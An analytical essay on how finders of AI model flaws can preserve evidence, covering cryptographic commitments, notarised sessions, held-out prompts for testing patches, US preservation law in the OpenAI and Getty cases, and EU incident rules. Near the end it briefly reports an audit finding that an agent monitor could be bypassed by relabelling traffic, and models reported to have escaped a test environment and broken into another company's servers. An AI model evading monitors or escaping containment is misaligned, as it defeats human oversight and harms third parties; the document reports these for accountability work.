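Forms for reporting AI flaws are a poor guide to what a finder should save. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave other details to an open text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the access route (a website, an API or another company's product) and the user's location. The team built a form with optional fields for further details, such as the session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation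 in its logs.

A finder who wants to convince strangers after the model has changed needs a fuller record:

- the complete text of every input and output, including earlier messages in the conversation and any system prompt the finder wrote
- the exact model name in the request, any name the service returned, and the access route
- the settings, such as temperature, and any tools or web search the model could use
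- the time of each request, with the time zone and the session identifier
- the number of attempts, including those in which the model behaved well
- the rule for deciding which answers count as failures
- the results of a second person who repeated the test

The access route matters because a finder who uses an unofficial service may blame the wrong company for a flaw. Some of these services claim to sell access to well-known models but give different answers. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit that traced 17 such services in 187 research papers. About 46 per cent of the endpoints the auditors checked failed a test of the model's identity.

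People who report a flaw often leave out how many times they tried to produce it. A model that gives dangerous advice in three of four conversations has a far more serious flaw than one that does so in three of 4,000, but the three saved conversations look the same. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to solve this problem at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The event tested the disclosure scheme that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. Its software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The judges most often rejected reports for showing one example of a known kind of failure without evidence of a systematic flaw.

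Even a careful finder can't record everything. While judging the reports, the DEF CON team discovered that OLMo's safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse but did not guarantee a refusal. The participants couldn't see this setting, and users of commercial models usually can't see such settings either.

Some evidence of a flaw can be illegal to keep. Longpre and colleagues warn that if a model produces sexual images of children, possessing the output may be a crime. Their form stops anyone who tries to report such material and directs them to the proper authorities.

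### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries to all its US search users, and people soon shared screenshots of absurd ones. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a very large number of the screenshots were fake, including some of dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. Google encouraged anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. But it admitted that other odd answers were real, including one about how many rocks a person should eat.

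Running the search was a good test of a screenshot only until Google changed the feature. Google had already made more than a dozen technical improvements by the time it gave this advice, so someone who then ran the search and saw nothing strange could not tell whether the screenshot was fake or Google had fixed the fault.

Other easy ways of saving a conversation have similar problems. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that users can edit exported text without leaving a trace, and that a shared link often shows whatever the provider's server currently holds. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead, because it may leave out an earlier message asking for the shocking answer and doesn't show how many times the user regenerated the reply before getting that one.

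### Proving when a record existed

A finder can prove how old a record is without showing it to anyone, by using a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The finder takes these steps:

1. Put the whole record in one file and add a nonce, which is a long random number.
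2. Calculate the file's hash.
3. Publish the hash, or send it to a timestamping service.
4. Tell the developer about the flaw.
5. Publish the file when the embargo ends, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the earlier one.

Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly produce a different file that fits the same string. The nonce keeps the commitment hiding. Without it, a developer that suspected a particular short prompt could hash guesses until one matched the published string. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which is about proving who owns a model, recommends a nonce and an independent timestamp because the owner likewise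 has to keep the secret now and prove it later.

Under the internet standard RFC 3161, a timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time, and readers have to trust that authority. OpenTimestamps instead ties the hash to a block of Bitcoin transactions, which nobody can feasibly rewrite. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) used both methods to timestamp the plan for an experiment on two OpenAI model snapshots before the experiment was run.

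The finder should wait for the timestamp to be confirmed before writing to the developer. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps for each step of its plan. For three steps, the Bitcoin block confirming the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the researchers' own logs show that the plan came first. A developer that can change a model within hours could exploit a similar gap in a finder's record.

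Anthropic uses commitments for the flaws its models find in other organisations' software, and its disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 hashes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, the public sees only a hash and a date. When the embargo ends, Anthropic releases the record behind the hash, which, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, includes a description of the flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list with a note. This prevents the trick of committing to several contradictory claims and later revealing only the one that came true.

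The dates on the dashboard are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. An outside timestamp would remove the doubt. The security firm VulnCheck also found several patches that seem to predate Anthropic's reports. The maintainers may have found those flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else. A commitment can't show who found a flaw first or whether a report led to the patch.

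A hash also doesn't prove that the model produced the text, so the finder needs a witness to prove where an answer came from. A finder could invent an answer, save it in a file and hash the file, and the hash would still match the file. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that the method proves that a file existed in a certain form by a certain time, but not that its contents are true or who wrote them.

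### Witnesses to the model's answers

The simplest witness is a second tester who repeats the finder's tests before the developer hears about the flaw. The second tester should use a separate account, send the same inputs as many times as the finder did and keep their own record. Two people could collude, but collusion is hard to believe if they work for organisations with different interests. Every extra person might leak a dangerous jailbreak, so for the worst flaws the second tester should be a body that already handles such material. CAISI came close to this role in the Fable dispute, since it tested both the old and the new safeguards.

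An escrow holder stores the record without testing anything. Storage prevents the finder from losing or altering the record but doesn't show that it was genuine. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), which covers decisions that rely on a model's output, does not count a check as independent if the same administrators control both the checker and the producer of the records. It also warns against assuming that a replacement model provides equivalent evidence. If the old model is no longer available, a test of its successor neither confirms nor refutes the finder's record.

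The witness can also be a computer. Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, but a user normally can't use the record of a TLS connection to prove to a third party what the server sent, because the user holds the same keys as the server and could have written both sides of the conversation. A tool called TLSNotary splits the user's side of the connection between the user and a notary. Neither can complete the connection alone, so the user can't forge the server's replies, and the notary never sees the text. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange, and the user can later reveal all or part of the exchange.

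The provider does not need to change anything, or even know about the notary. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tested the method on five commercial models. A short request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and about 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the time had risen to 6.6 seconds, because every new request repeats the whole conversation so far. The public notary they tested accepts only 4 kilobytes of input per session, which is too little for many long jailbreaks, but they also ran their own notary with a 64-kilobyte limit.

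A notary's signature is reliable only if the notary is honest, which *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) calls an important downside of the method. A finder who runs the only notary cannot convince a sceptic, so Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the role among several independent parties. Even an honest notary shows only that the provider's server sent the answer, not which model wrote it.

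The developer's own signature would be the most convincing evidence, because the developer could hardly disown an answer it had signed. In Guan's design, the provider signs each API response in a way that ties the user's request to the complete answer, so any later edit to either would be detectable. The signature does not prove which weights the provider used or whether it added a hidden prompt. Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the provider jointly sign a running record of the whole account, including regenerated answers and deleted conversations. If the finder disclosed the full record, it could also show how many attempts came before the failure. In a realistic test, the security data added only 0.9 per cent to storage.

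*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a stronger record. The model runs in a protected area of a processor, which signs hashes of the full input and output together with a fingerprint of the model and an outside timestamp. The input includes the system prompt, which FlashProve's fingerprint leaves out.

These designs need the provider's cooperation, and developers may hesitate because signed answers make complaints harder to dismiss. The closest thing to an official standard is the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which covers text as well as images. According to the picture-industry body CEPIC, it suggests that providers add digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks, and it makes logging optional. The code is meant to show that AI made a piece of content, but a finder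 also has to show which input produced it.

### Holding back some of the examples

If the finder gives the developer every failing prompt, the developer can block those prompts without fixing the flaw, and the finder's tests will then pass even though the flaw remains. Transluce tries to give the developer specific, representative and reproducible examples, but its disclosure policy has an exception for this problem, headed "Evaluation Integrity", under which it may withhold some examples, such as a subset of the attack strings.

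The finder should choose the held-out examples at random. Otherwise the developer can say that the finder kept back the hardest ones. To let others check the choice, the finder could commit to a numbered list of prompts, then select which ones to report using a random number that the US standards agency NIST publishes later. Panossian assigned experimental conditions in a similar way, using a NIST number published after the plan was sealed. Each prompt needs its own hash and nonce, so that the finder can reveal some now and the rest after the retest.

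The held-out prompts are hard to keep secret because the finder had to send all of them to the hosted model to learn which ones fail, so the developer may have them in its logs. If the report includes a session identifier, the developer can use it to find the account that sent them. The finder can avoid this by running the held-out prompts from a separate account or having the independent tester run them, and by giving the developer identifiers only for the reported examples.

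A random split also fails if all the prompts are rewordings of one trick, because a patch that blocks only that trick will stop the held-out prompts too and look like a general repair. The full list should therefore cover several topics and techniques.

### A worked test of a repair

Suppose a finder has 200 prompts designed to trigger a flaw, and half of them succeed. The finder splits the list at random, reports 60 prompts and holds out 140, with half failing in each set. The developer then announces a fix, and the finder runs all 200 again. The numbers are invented:

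| | Reported prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 140 |
| Failures before the patch | 30 (50%) | 70 (50%) |
| Failures after the patch | 2 (3.3%) | 63 (45%) |

A test of two proportions shows whether chance could explain the gap between 3.3 and 45 per cent. It starts by assuming that the patch worked equally well on both sets, which would give them a common failure rate, p:

p = (2 + 63) / (60 + 140) = 0.325

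The standard error measures how far apart the two rates would typically fall by luck alone:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) × (1/60 + 1/140)) = √(0.325 × 0.675 × 0.0238) ≈ 0.072

Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives z:

z = (0.450 − 0.033) / 0.072 ≈ 5.8

If the patch had worked equally well on both sets, a z above about 2 would be unusual, and a value of 5.8 would occur less than once in 100 million trials. The two sets of prompts differ only by a random draw, so the likely explanation is that the developer had seen one set and not the other. Such a narrow repair doesn't prove bad faith, since a team that trains a filter on 60 examples may sincerely expect it to catch the rest. If only 6 of the 140 held-out prompts had failed, the rates would have been 3.3 and 4.3 per cent. Chance could easily explain that gap, and the finder could have called the repair general.

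The finder may also want to know whether the patch helped the held-out prompts at all, since their failures fell from 70 to 63. Each prompt ran once before the patch and once after it, so the results are paired and the test above would be wrong for them. McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs, ignores every prompt whose result stayed the same and counts the changes in each direction. Suppose 16 held-out prompts stopped failing and 9 began to fail. If the patch did nothing for them, each change was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 25 tosses, a split of 16 to 9 or a more uneven one turns up about 23 per cent of the time, so the fall from 70 to 63 is poor evidence of any improvement. If 28 of the reported prompts stopped failing and none began to, a split that uneven would turn up by chance about once in 134 million times.

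The test of two proportions also suits Reuters' two rounds of requests to Grok (45 failures in 55, then 29 in 43). Treated as separate samples, the rounds give a z of about 1.6. If nothing had changed between them, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Using the same list of prompts in both rounds usually allows a smaller change to be detected.

A model's answers are partly random, so the finder should run each prompt several times and decide beforehand how many bad answers count as a failure. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* recommends fixing the scoring rule, the number of repetitions and the statistical method before anyone looks at the results. Scoring the answers is harder to get right than the arithmetic, and whoever does it shouldn't know which answers came after the patch.

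Many researchers now have another AI model score the answers. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Claude classified the material, and further readings by Claude had to meet a preset standard, typically agreement in 27 of 30 random cases. A model that agrees with itself may still be wrong, and people reviewed only a small part of the work. The scoring model can also change between the two rounds, which would look like a repair. To rule this out, the finder can have the same version score the old and new answers together.

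### Does withholding examples slow the repair?

A developer can object that the finder prolongs the harm by holding out prompts to test the repair, because every extra example helps engineers find the cause of the flaw and users remain exposed to those prompts in the meantime.

The usual reply is that representative examples are enough. Developers claim to work this way. Google, for example, wrote of its search summaries that it looks for patterns in the examples rather than simply fixing queries one by one, and makes changes that help with broad sets of queries, including new ones. If so, 60 well-chosen prompts should serve nearly as well as 200. Suppose ten of the 200 use a particular trick. A developer given 60 at random would have a less than 3 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten.

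The reply is weaker for rare tricks. If only two of the 200 prompts use a particular trick, the draw misses both about 49 per cent of the time, and the developer can't repair a flaw it hasn't seen. When a rare prompt is also dangerous, the finder should report it even if it isn't drawn, and leave it out of the comparison. For the rest, the finder can describe every known type of failure and withhold only the exact prompts.

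The delay can also be short, because the finder can run the retest on the day the developer announces the patch and hand over the held-out prompts if the model still fails on them. It is best to use only half of these prompts, 70 in this example, so that if the first repair fails, the finder has fresh prompts to test the second.

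## Litigants, the duty to preserve and lost evidence

Under US law, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it. This gives people who may sue a developer a protection that most researchers lack. Writing to the developer first may therefore save evidence as well as prompt a silent patch.

### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve can begin before anyone files a suit. Under *Fujitsu v Federal Express*, a 2001 appeals ruling, it arises once a party knows that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should know that it may be relevant to a future case. The party must then suspend its routine deletion of that material, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. If it then loses or destroys the evidence, it commits spoliation.

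A demand letter, which sets out a claim against a company, makes it hard for the company to argue later that it did not expect a lawsuit. The letter can also list what to keep. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023 and wrote on 23 January 2024 to remind the company to preserve users' requests to its models and the models' output. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers now suing OpenAI, recount this in a motion for sanctions.

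An ordinary flaw report is less certain to trigger the duty to preserve evidence. A researcher who writes that a chatbot is biased and that a paper will follow in 90 days is threatening publicity, not a lawsuit. But if the report describes a user whom the chatbot harmed, the developer has reason to expect a claim from that user or the user's family and should keep the evidence. A researcher can't create the same duty by threatening a lawsuit without a plausible claim.

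The duty to preserve evidence generally falls on the likely parties to the suit. If the flaw appeared on another company's platform, that company may have no duty to keep its logs until it receives a subpoena, so a litigant should seek one early.

People who sue have to preserve evidence too. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. A finder who may sue should therefore keep every test, though the developer won't necessarily see them all. In *Tremblay v OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT as the lawyers' protected work, and let the plaintiffs withhold tests they had not used in their complaint. This protects a legal team's strategy, but the court may never learn how many attempts it took to produce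 the failures.

### What a court can do about lost data

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs electronic evidence that a party has lost. A judge has to answer up to five questions:

1. Should the party have kept the information because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it from another source?
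4. Did the loss harm the other side's case?
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the judge cannot impose sanctions under this rule. If the first four answers are yes, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as barring the party from using what remains of a damaged dataset. The heaviest sanctions require a finding of intent, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

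Suppose a developer receives a demand letter on Monday about dangerous medical advice, and on Tuesday overwrites the system prompt that caused it. If the developer's records still contain the old prompt, it can recover the text and no sanction follows. If they don't, the developer will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps, because saving a page of text takes almost no effort. Intent would be harder to prove, since the developer had a good reason to edit the prompt. The litigant would have to show why the developer kept no copy.

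The better a finder's own record of the flaw, the more easily a developer can argue, on the third and fourth questions, that the record replaces the lost data or that the loss did no harm. But a good record also helps to prove the claim, and proving the claim is worth far more than the chance of a sanction.

Disobeying a court order is easier to punish, because a judge can sanction it under Rule 37(b) without finding any intent to deprive. News Plaintiffs cite a New York decision in which the court treated ordinary negligence as sufficient. A litigant who fears that a patch will destroy evidence is therefore better protected by an order than by a letter alone.

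### Repairs as evidence of fault

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 largely removes a developer's reason to worry that a jury will see a patch as an admission of fault. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The court may still admit it for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

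The rule limits what a jury hears. It doesn't change what the company has to keep or hand over, so the injured person's lawyers can still demand the records of a patch and the version it replaced.

The rule against using later repairs to prove a defect applies only to repairs made after the injury. OpenAI began to roll back GPT-4o's flattering update on 28 April 2025. Someone the model harmed on 26 April could not use the rollback to prove a defect, but the rule would not exclude that evidence for someone harmed in June, because the rollback came before the injury.

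Many federal courts apply the rule to the repair itself but not to the company's investigation of what went wrong. A jury might therefore hear a developer's public explanation of a failure even if it never hears about the patch. The law gives developers a reason to repair a model quickly but say little about why, which favours silent patches.

State rules can differ. California's Evidence Code bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence or culpable conduct. But in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court declined to apply that bar to strict liability claims, in which a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. This matters for AI because some of the most important lawsuits over a chatbot's behaviour are in California's state courts.

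### Does the duty cover the model itself?

An output log contains what a model wrote, but a dispute about a flaw may also require the model that wrote it. The argument for keeping the model is short:

1. A company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant information.
2. If the claim is about how a model behaved, the version that gave the answers is relevant, along with its system prompt and filters.
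3. The developer can store copies of these and still patch the live service.

Therefore a developer that expects such a claim should keep that version before replacing it.

The first premise is settled law, and the federal rules define electronic information broadly enough to include a model's weights, the text of a prompt and the settings of a filter. The second premise is strongest when someone claims a product was defective, because tests of a later version can't show what the earlier one would have done.

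A factory that repairs a broken press may destroy the evidence of what was wrong with it, but a software developer can copy the files before patching a flaw. The developer can therefore protect users and preserve the evidence. Rebuilding the software around the model a year later could still take a lot of engineering work, and a judge would weigh the cost against the value of the evidence.

No widely reported order yet requires a developer to keep a particular model version, system prompt or filter. Judges have dealt mainly with outputs and training data. Marshall, Matthews and Walsh, lawyers at McGuireWoods, describe a May 2025 order in the publishers' case as one of the first to treat AI-generated content as electronic information subject to a legal hold. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025), the magistrate judge, Ona Wang,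 ordered OpenAI that October to hand over internal messages on subjects including its deletion of material from Library Genesis, an unauthorised online library. Authors suing the company planned to file their own spoliation motion over lost data about books.

Wang's order of March 2026 is the closest a court has come to recovering an old version of a model. She told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Outsiders can no longer query ChatGPT as it was then, but they can study what it wrote. The logs are an imperfect substitute because they show only how the model answered the questions users happened to ask, while an expert with access to the old model could ask new ones.

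The question may become pressing in the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the suits it covers, including *Shamblin* and *Lacey*, which both concern suicides. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve cases the court brought together in February 2026. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, they arise from GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact.

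OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month. Withdrawing a model from the public isn't spoliation if the company keeps it, but OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times without changing its name. To test a claim about a conversation in March 2025, for example, an expert would need the version in use at the time and the system prompt that went with it.

In *Victor Valley Union High School District v Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that under state law the duty to preserve evidence begins when litigation is probable or likely, and that a company cannot then excuse a loss by pointing to its routine deletion of data. A developer that replaces models every few months could easily breach this duty by following its normal schedule.

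### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The publishers' case against OpenAI shows that a preservation letter may achieve little without a court order. The publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, so they want to see its output logs. OpenAI normally purges a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, and it also removes "temporary chats". It continued to delete both after the Times sued.

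In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to keep the logs. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. After a hearing, Wang refused to order the "wholesale preservation" of users' conversations, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2025).

The publishers raised the matter again on 7 May. On 13 May, almost 16 months after the Times's letter, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

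On 16 May, Wang (2025), in *Order*, refused OpenAI's request to reconsider. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the conversations. If such users deleted their chats more often than others, the remaining logs would be misleading. Wang did not find that this had happened. She left open whether the deleted logs were relevant and whether keeping them was worth the burden, and asked both sides how they could check whether the deleted logs differed from the rest.

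An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose users delete a third of all conversations, and 3 per cent of the deleted ones contain a copied article, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. The true share is then:

(2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 3%) ≈ 1.7%

Even a large sample of the surviving logs would show copying in only 1 per cent of them. If deletion is unrelated to copying, the rate is the same among all the logs, including the deleted ones, and the publishers lose little.

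In June OpenAI objected to the order before the district judge, Sidney Stein. OpenAI (2025) argued that courts should order preservation only if they have a substantial basis for believing it will be useful, and that the publishers had no evidence that people deleted chats to hide copying. It said the order relied on a guess to take away users' control over conversations about their health, money and relationships, and that compliance would take months of engineering work.

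Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, made a similar case to the public in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). He explained that the order did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. Wang had also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies, from the order. If a flaw appears only in a service that keeps no logs, the user's own copy may be the only evidence of what the model wrote.

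OpenAI was right that the publishers had little evidence about deleted chats, but the publishers could hardly have obtained any while OpenAI was deleting them. A short hold on deletion while someone compares a sample of deleted and retained logs would address both concerns. Keeping everything indefinitely is much harder to justify, because it affects the privacy of people who have no part in the lawsuit. The court ordered a sampling exercise, but its results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' motion.

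The two sides agreed to end the continuing duty as of 26 September, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed. The agreement left both sides' duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged.

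Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise developers to build controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A developer that receives a flaw report could then keep the affected conversations and continue deleting the rest.

The order may also have preserved evidence for the GPT-4o cases. Conversations that users deleted while the flattering update was live, in late April 2025, could still have been on OpenAI's systems when Wang issued the order on 13 May. Lightcap describes the stored data as running from April to September 2025. If OpenAI kept those chats, they might show how the model answered those users. But OpenAI restricts use of the data to meeting its legal obligations, so the GPT-4o plaintiffs would probably need their own order to see it.

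### The sanctions motion of July 2026

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with users' identities removed. She found that even conversations with no copied material were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. National Law Review reports that Stein upheld her order.

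OpenAI delivered the sample in December with 19 billion redactions. It delivered a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because the originals no longer existed, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, the replacements make up about 9 per cent of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10. They matter little if the missing conversations resembled the rest, but the publishers' expert disputes that the sample is representative.

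The publishers also say the sample is their main source of evidence about conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web articles to answer a question. An older collection of 78 million conversations, which OpenAI had compiled by June 2023, includes none of these. Even a large archive of old logs can therefore be useless for proving what a later version of the product did.

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, as saying that OpenAI had lied to the court. Steven Lieberman, who represents the New York Daily News, accused the company of hiding and destroying evidence, according to the Free Speech Center. These are allegations, and the court has made far narrower findings:

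| Issue | What the publishers allege | What Wang has found or said | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching logs and training data | For two years OpenAI denied that it could run searches for which it already had tools | OpenAI's objections frustrated the first questioning of its witness, who was also ill-prepared | The publishers are mischaracterising events |
| Deletion after 13 May 2025 | OpenAI took no steps to comply with the order | In February 2026 she called compliance "an ongoing issue" | In May 2025 OpenAI said it had begun the engineering work |
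| Redactions in the sample | OpenAI made the data useless until the deadline was near | In January 2026 she called the data "unusable" | The redactions were "intentionally robust" |

Wang's comments in the table are quotations from orders and hearings that the publishers chose for their motion. In her order of 16 May 2025, she also wrote that she appreciated the steps OpenAI had already begun to take. She was relying on OpenAI's own account, in which the company warned that compliance was "not a switch-flip".

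The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show substantial and systematic use of their articles. They also want the judge to tell the jury about these findings, and OpenAI to pay their legal costs. Barring OpenAI from relying on the sample fits Rule 37(e)'s limited remedies, because it would stop the company benefiting from data that its own deletions had damaged. Treating the use of the articles as established would settle a central factual dispute in the publishers' favour, so that request needs much stronger grounds.

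Under Rule 37(e), those grounds would have to include intent. The publishers infer intent because OpenAI kept deleting its logs while denying that it could search them. But OpenAI had also promised users that it would delete the conversations. Even if it misled the court about its search tools, that would not prove that it deleted the conversations to keep them from the publishers. The publishers cite Stein's own ruling that a judge may infer intent from a failure to preserve documents even if the party has a credible explanation. They also rely on Rule 37(b), under which they need to show only that OpenAI disobeyed an order.

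OpenAI answered in mid-August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI considers the conduct at issue routine in a heavily contested case.

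Two and a half years after the Times's letter, the parties were still arguing about what OpenAI should have kept. OpenAI's running account of the lawsuit, with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had also not yet decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

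### Getty's evidence, version by version

The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, and the result depended on which version of a model had produced the evidence. Getty sued over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that sometimes added distorted copies of the watermarks used by Getty and its iStock brand.

The judge, Joanna Smith, found that some of these images infringed Getty's trade marks. The 1.x versions of the model, used through Stability's own services, produced the iStock watermarks, and version 2.1 produced a Getty Images watermark. Getty's claims about two later versions, XL and 1.6, failed because it had no evidence that any UK user had received a watermark from them. Smith called her findings "historic and extremely limited" in scope.

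If Getty had recorded only that "Stable Diffusion" produced the watermarks, it could not have matched them to the versions the court held Stability responsible for. Getty also had an advantage over someone suing over a hosted model, because Stability's early models were available to download and experts could still run them.

Getty had also claimed that the model's images copied some of its photographs, but it dropped this claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced those images. The block gave Getty much of what it could have won in court, so it had little reason to continue. A researcher would still have wanted to know whether other prompts produced the same photographs. A narrow patch can satisfy a litigant who wants particular outputs to stop, but someone seeking damages for past harm still has to prove what the model did before the patch.

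### What regulators can require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

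The provider must inform the authorities but does not need their permission, so it could change the system a minute after telling them. Article 73(6) also does not expressly require it to keep a copy of the old version. The rule refers to investigations that alter the system, so a provider might argue that an emergency patch is a corrective action and is not covered. That reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose, because a patch can destroy the same evidence. It would be better to save the old version, tell the authorities and then patch, which need not take more than a few hours.

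Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now it has little practical effect. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The new dates are December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents under Article 55, which has no equivalent of Article 73(6). Even if Article 73(6) had been in force, it therefore probably would not have stopped OpenAI from replacing the flattering GPT-4o before telling anyone.

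On 8 January 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, to order X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. This extended an earlier order about X's algorithms. The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on 26 January.

The order was well timed, because it was in place the day before X began to restrict Grok's image tools. It rightly left X free to keep repairing Grok, because the images were harming people every day.

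The Commission's public description of the order mentions documents and data but not model versions. X's internal messages could show what its engineers changed and what they knew about the flaw. Investigators would need either the logs of users' requests or a working copy of Grok as it stood in early January to find out how often the old safeguards failed. It is unclear whether X had to keep such a copy. As announced, the order expires on 31 December 2026 unless the Commission extends it.

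## Auditors, confidentiality terms and reporting channels

An auditor, an outsider who checks a developer's systems or safety claims, usually has to negotiate for evidence of a flaw, whereas a court can order the developer to hand it over. The developer may grant access if the auditor agrees to keep some findings confidential and let the developer read the report first. Independent finders get much less access, yet some reporting channels also require them to stay silent.

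### What auditors gain and give up

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators have no more access to a model than an ordinary user does. The few with deeper access usually get it under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of such assessments and what the evaluators publish.

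Auditors with deeper access can find flaws that no customer could. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent's traffic could bypass it if a single setting was changed to relabel that traffic. If Anthropic had found and fixed this flaw alone, nobody outside the company would have known about it.

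Even auditors working on site may see only part of the evidence. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

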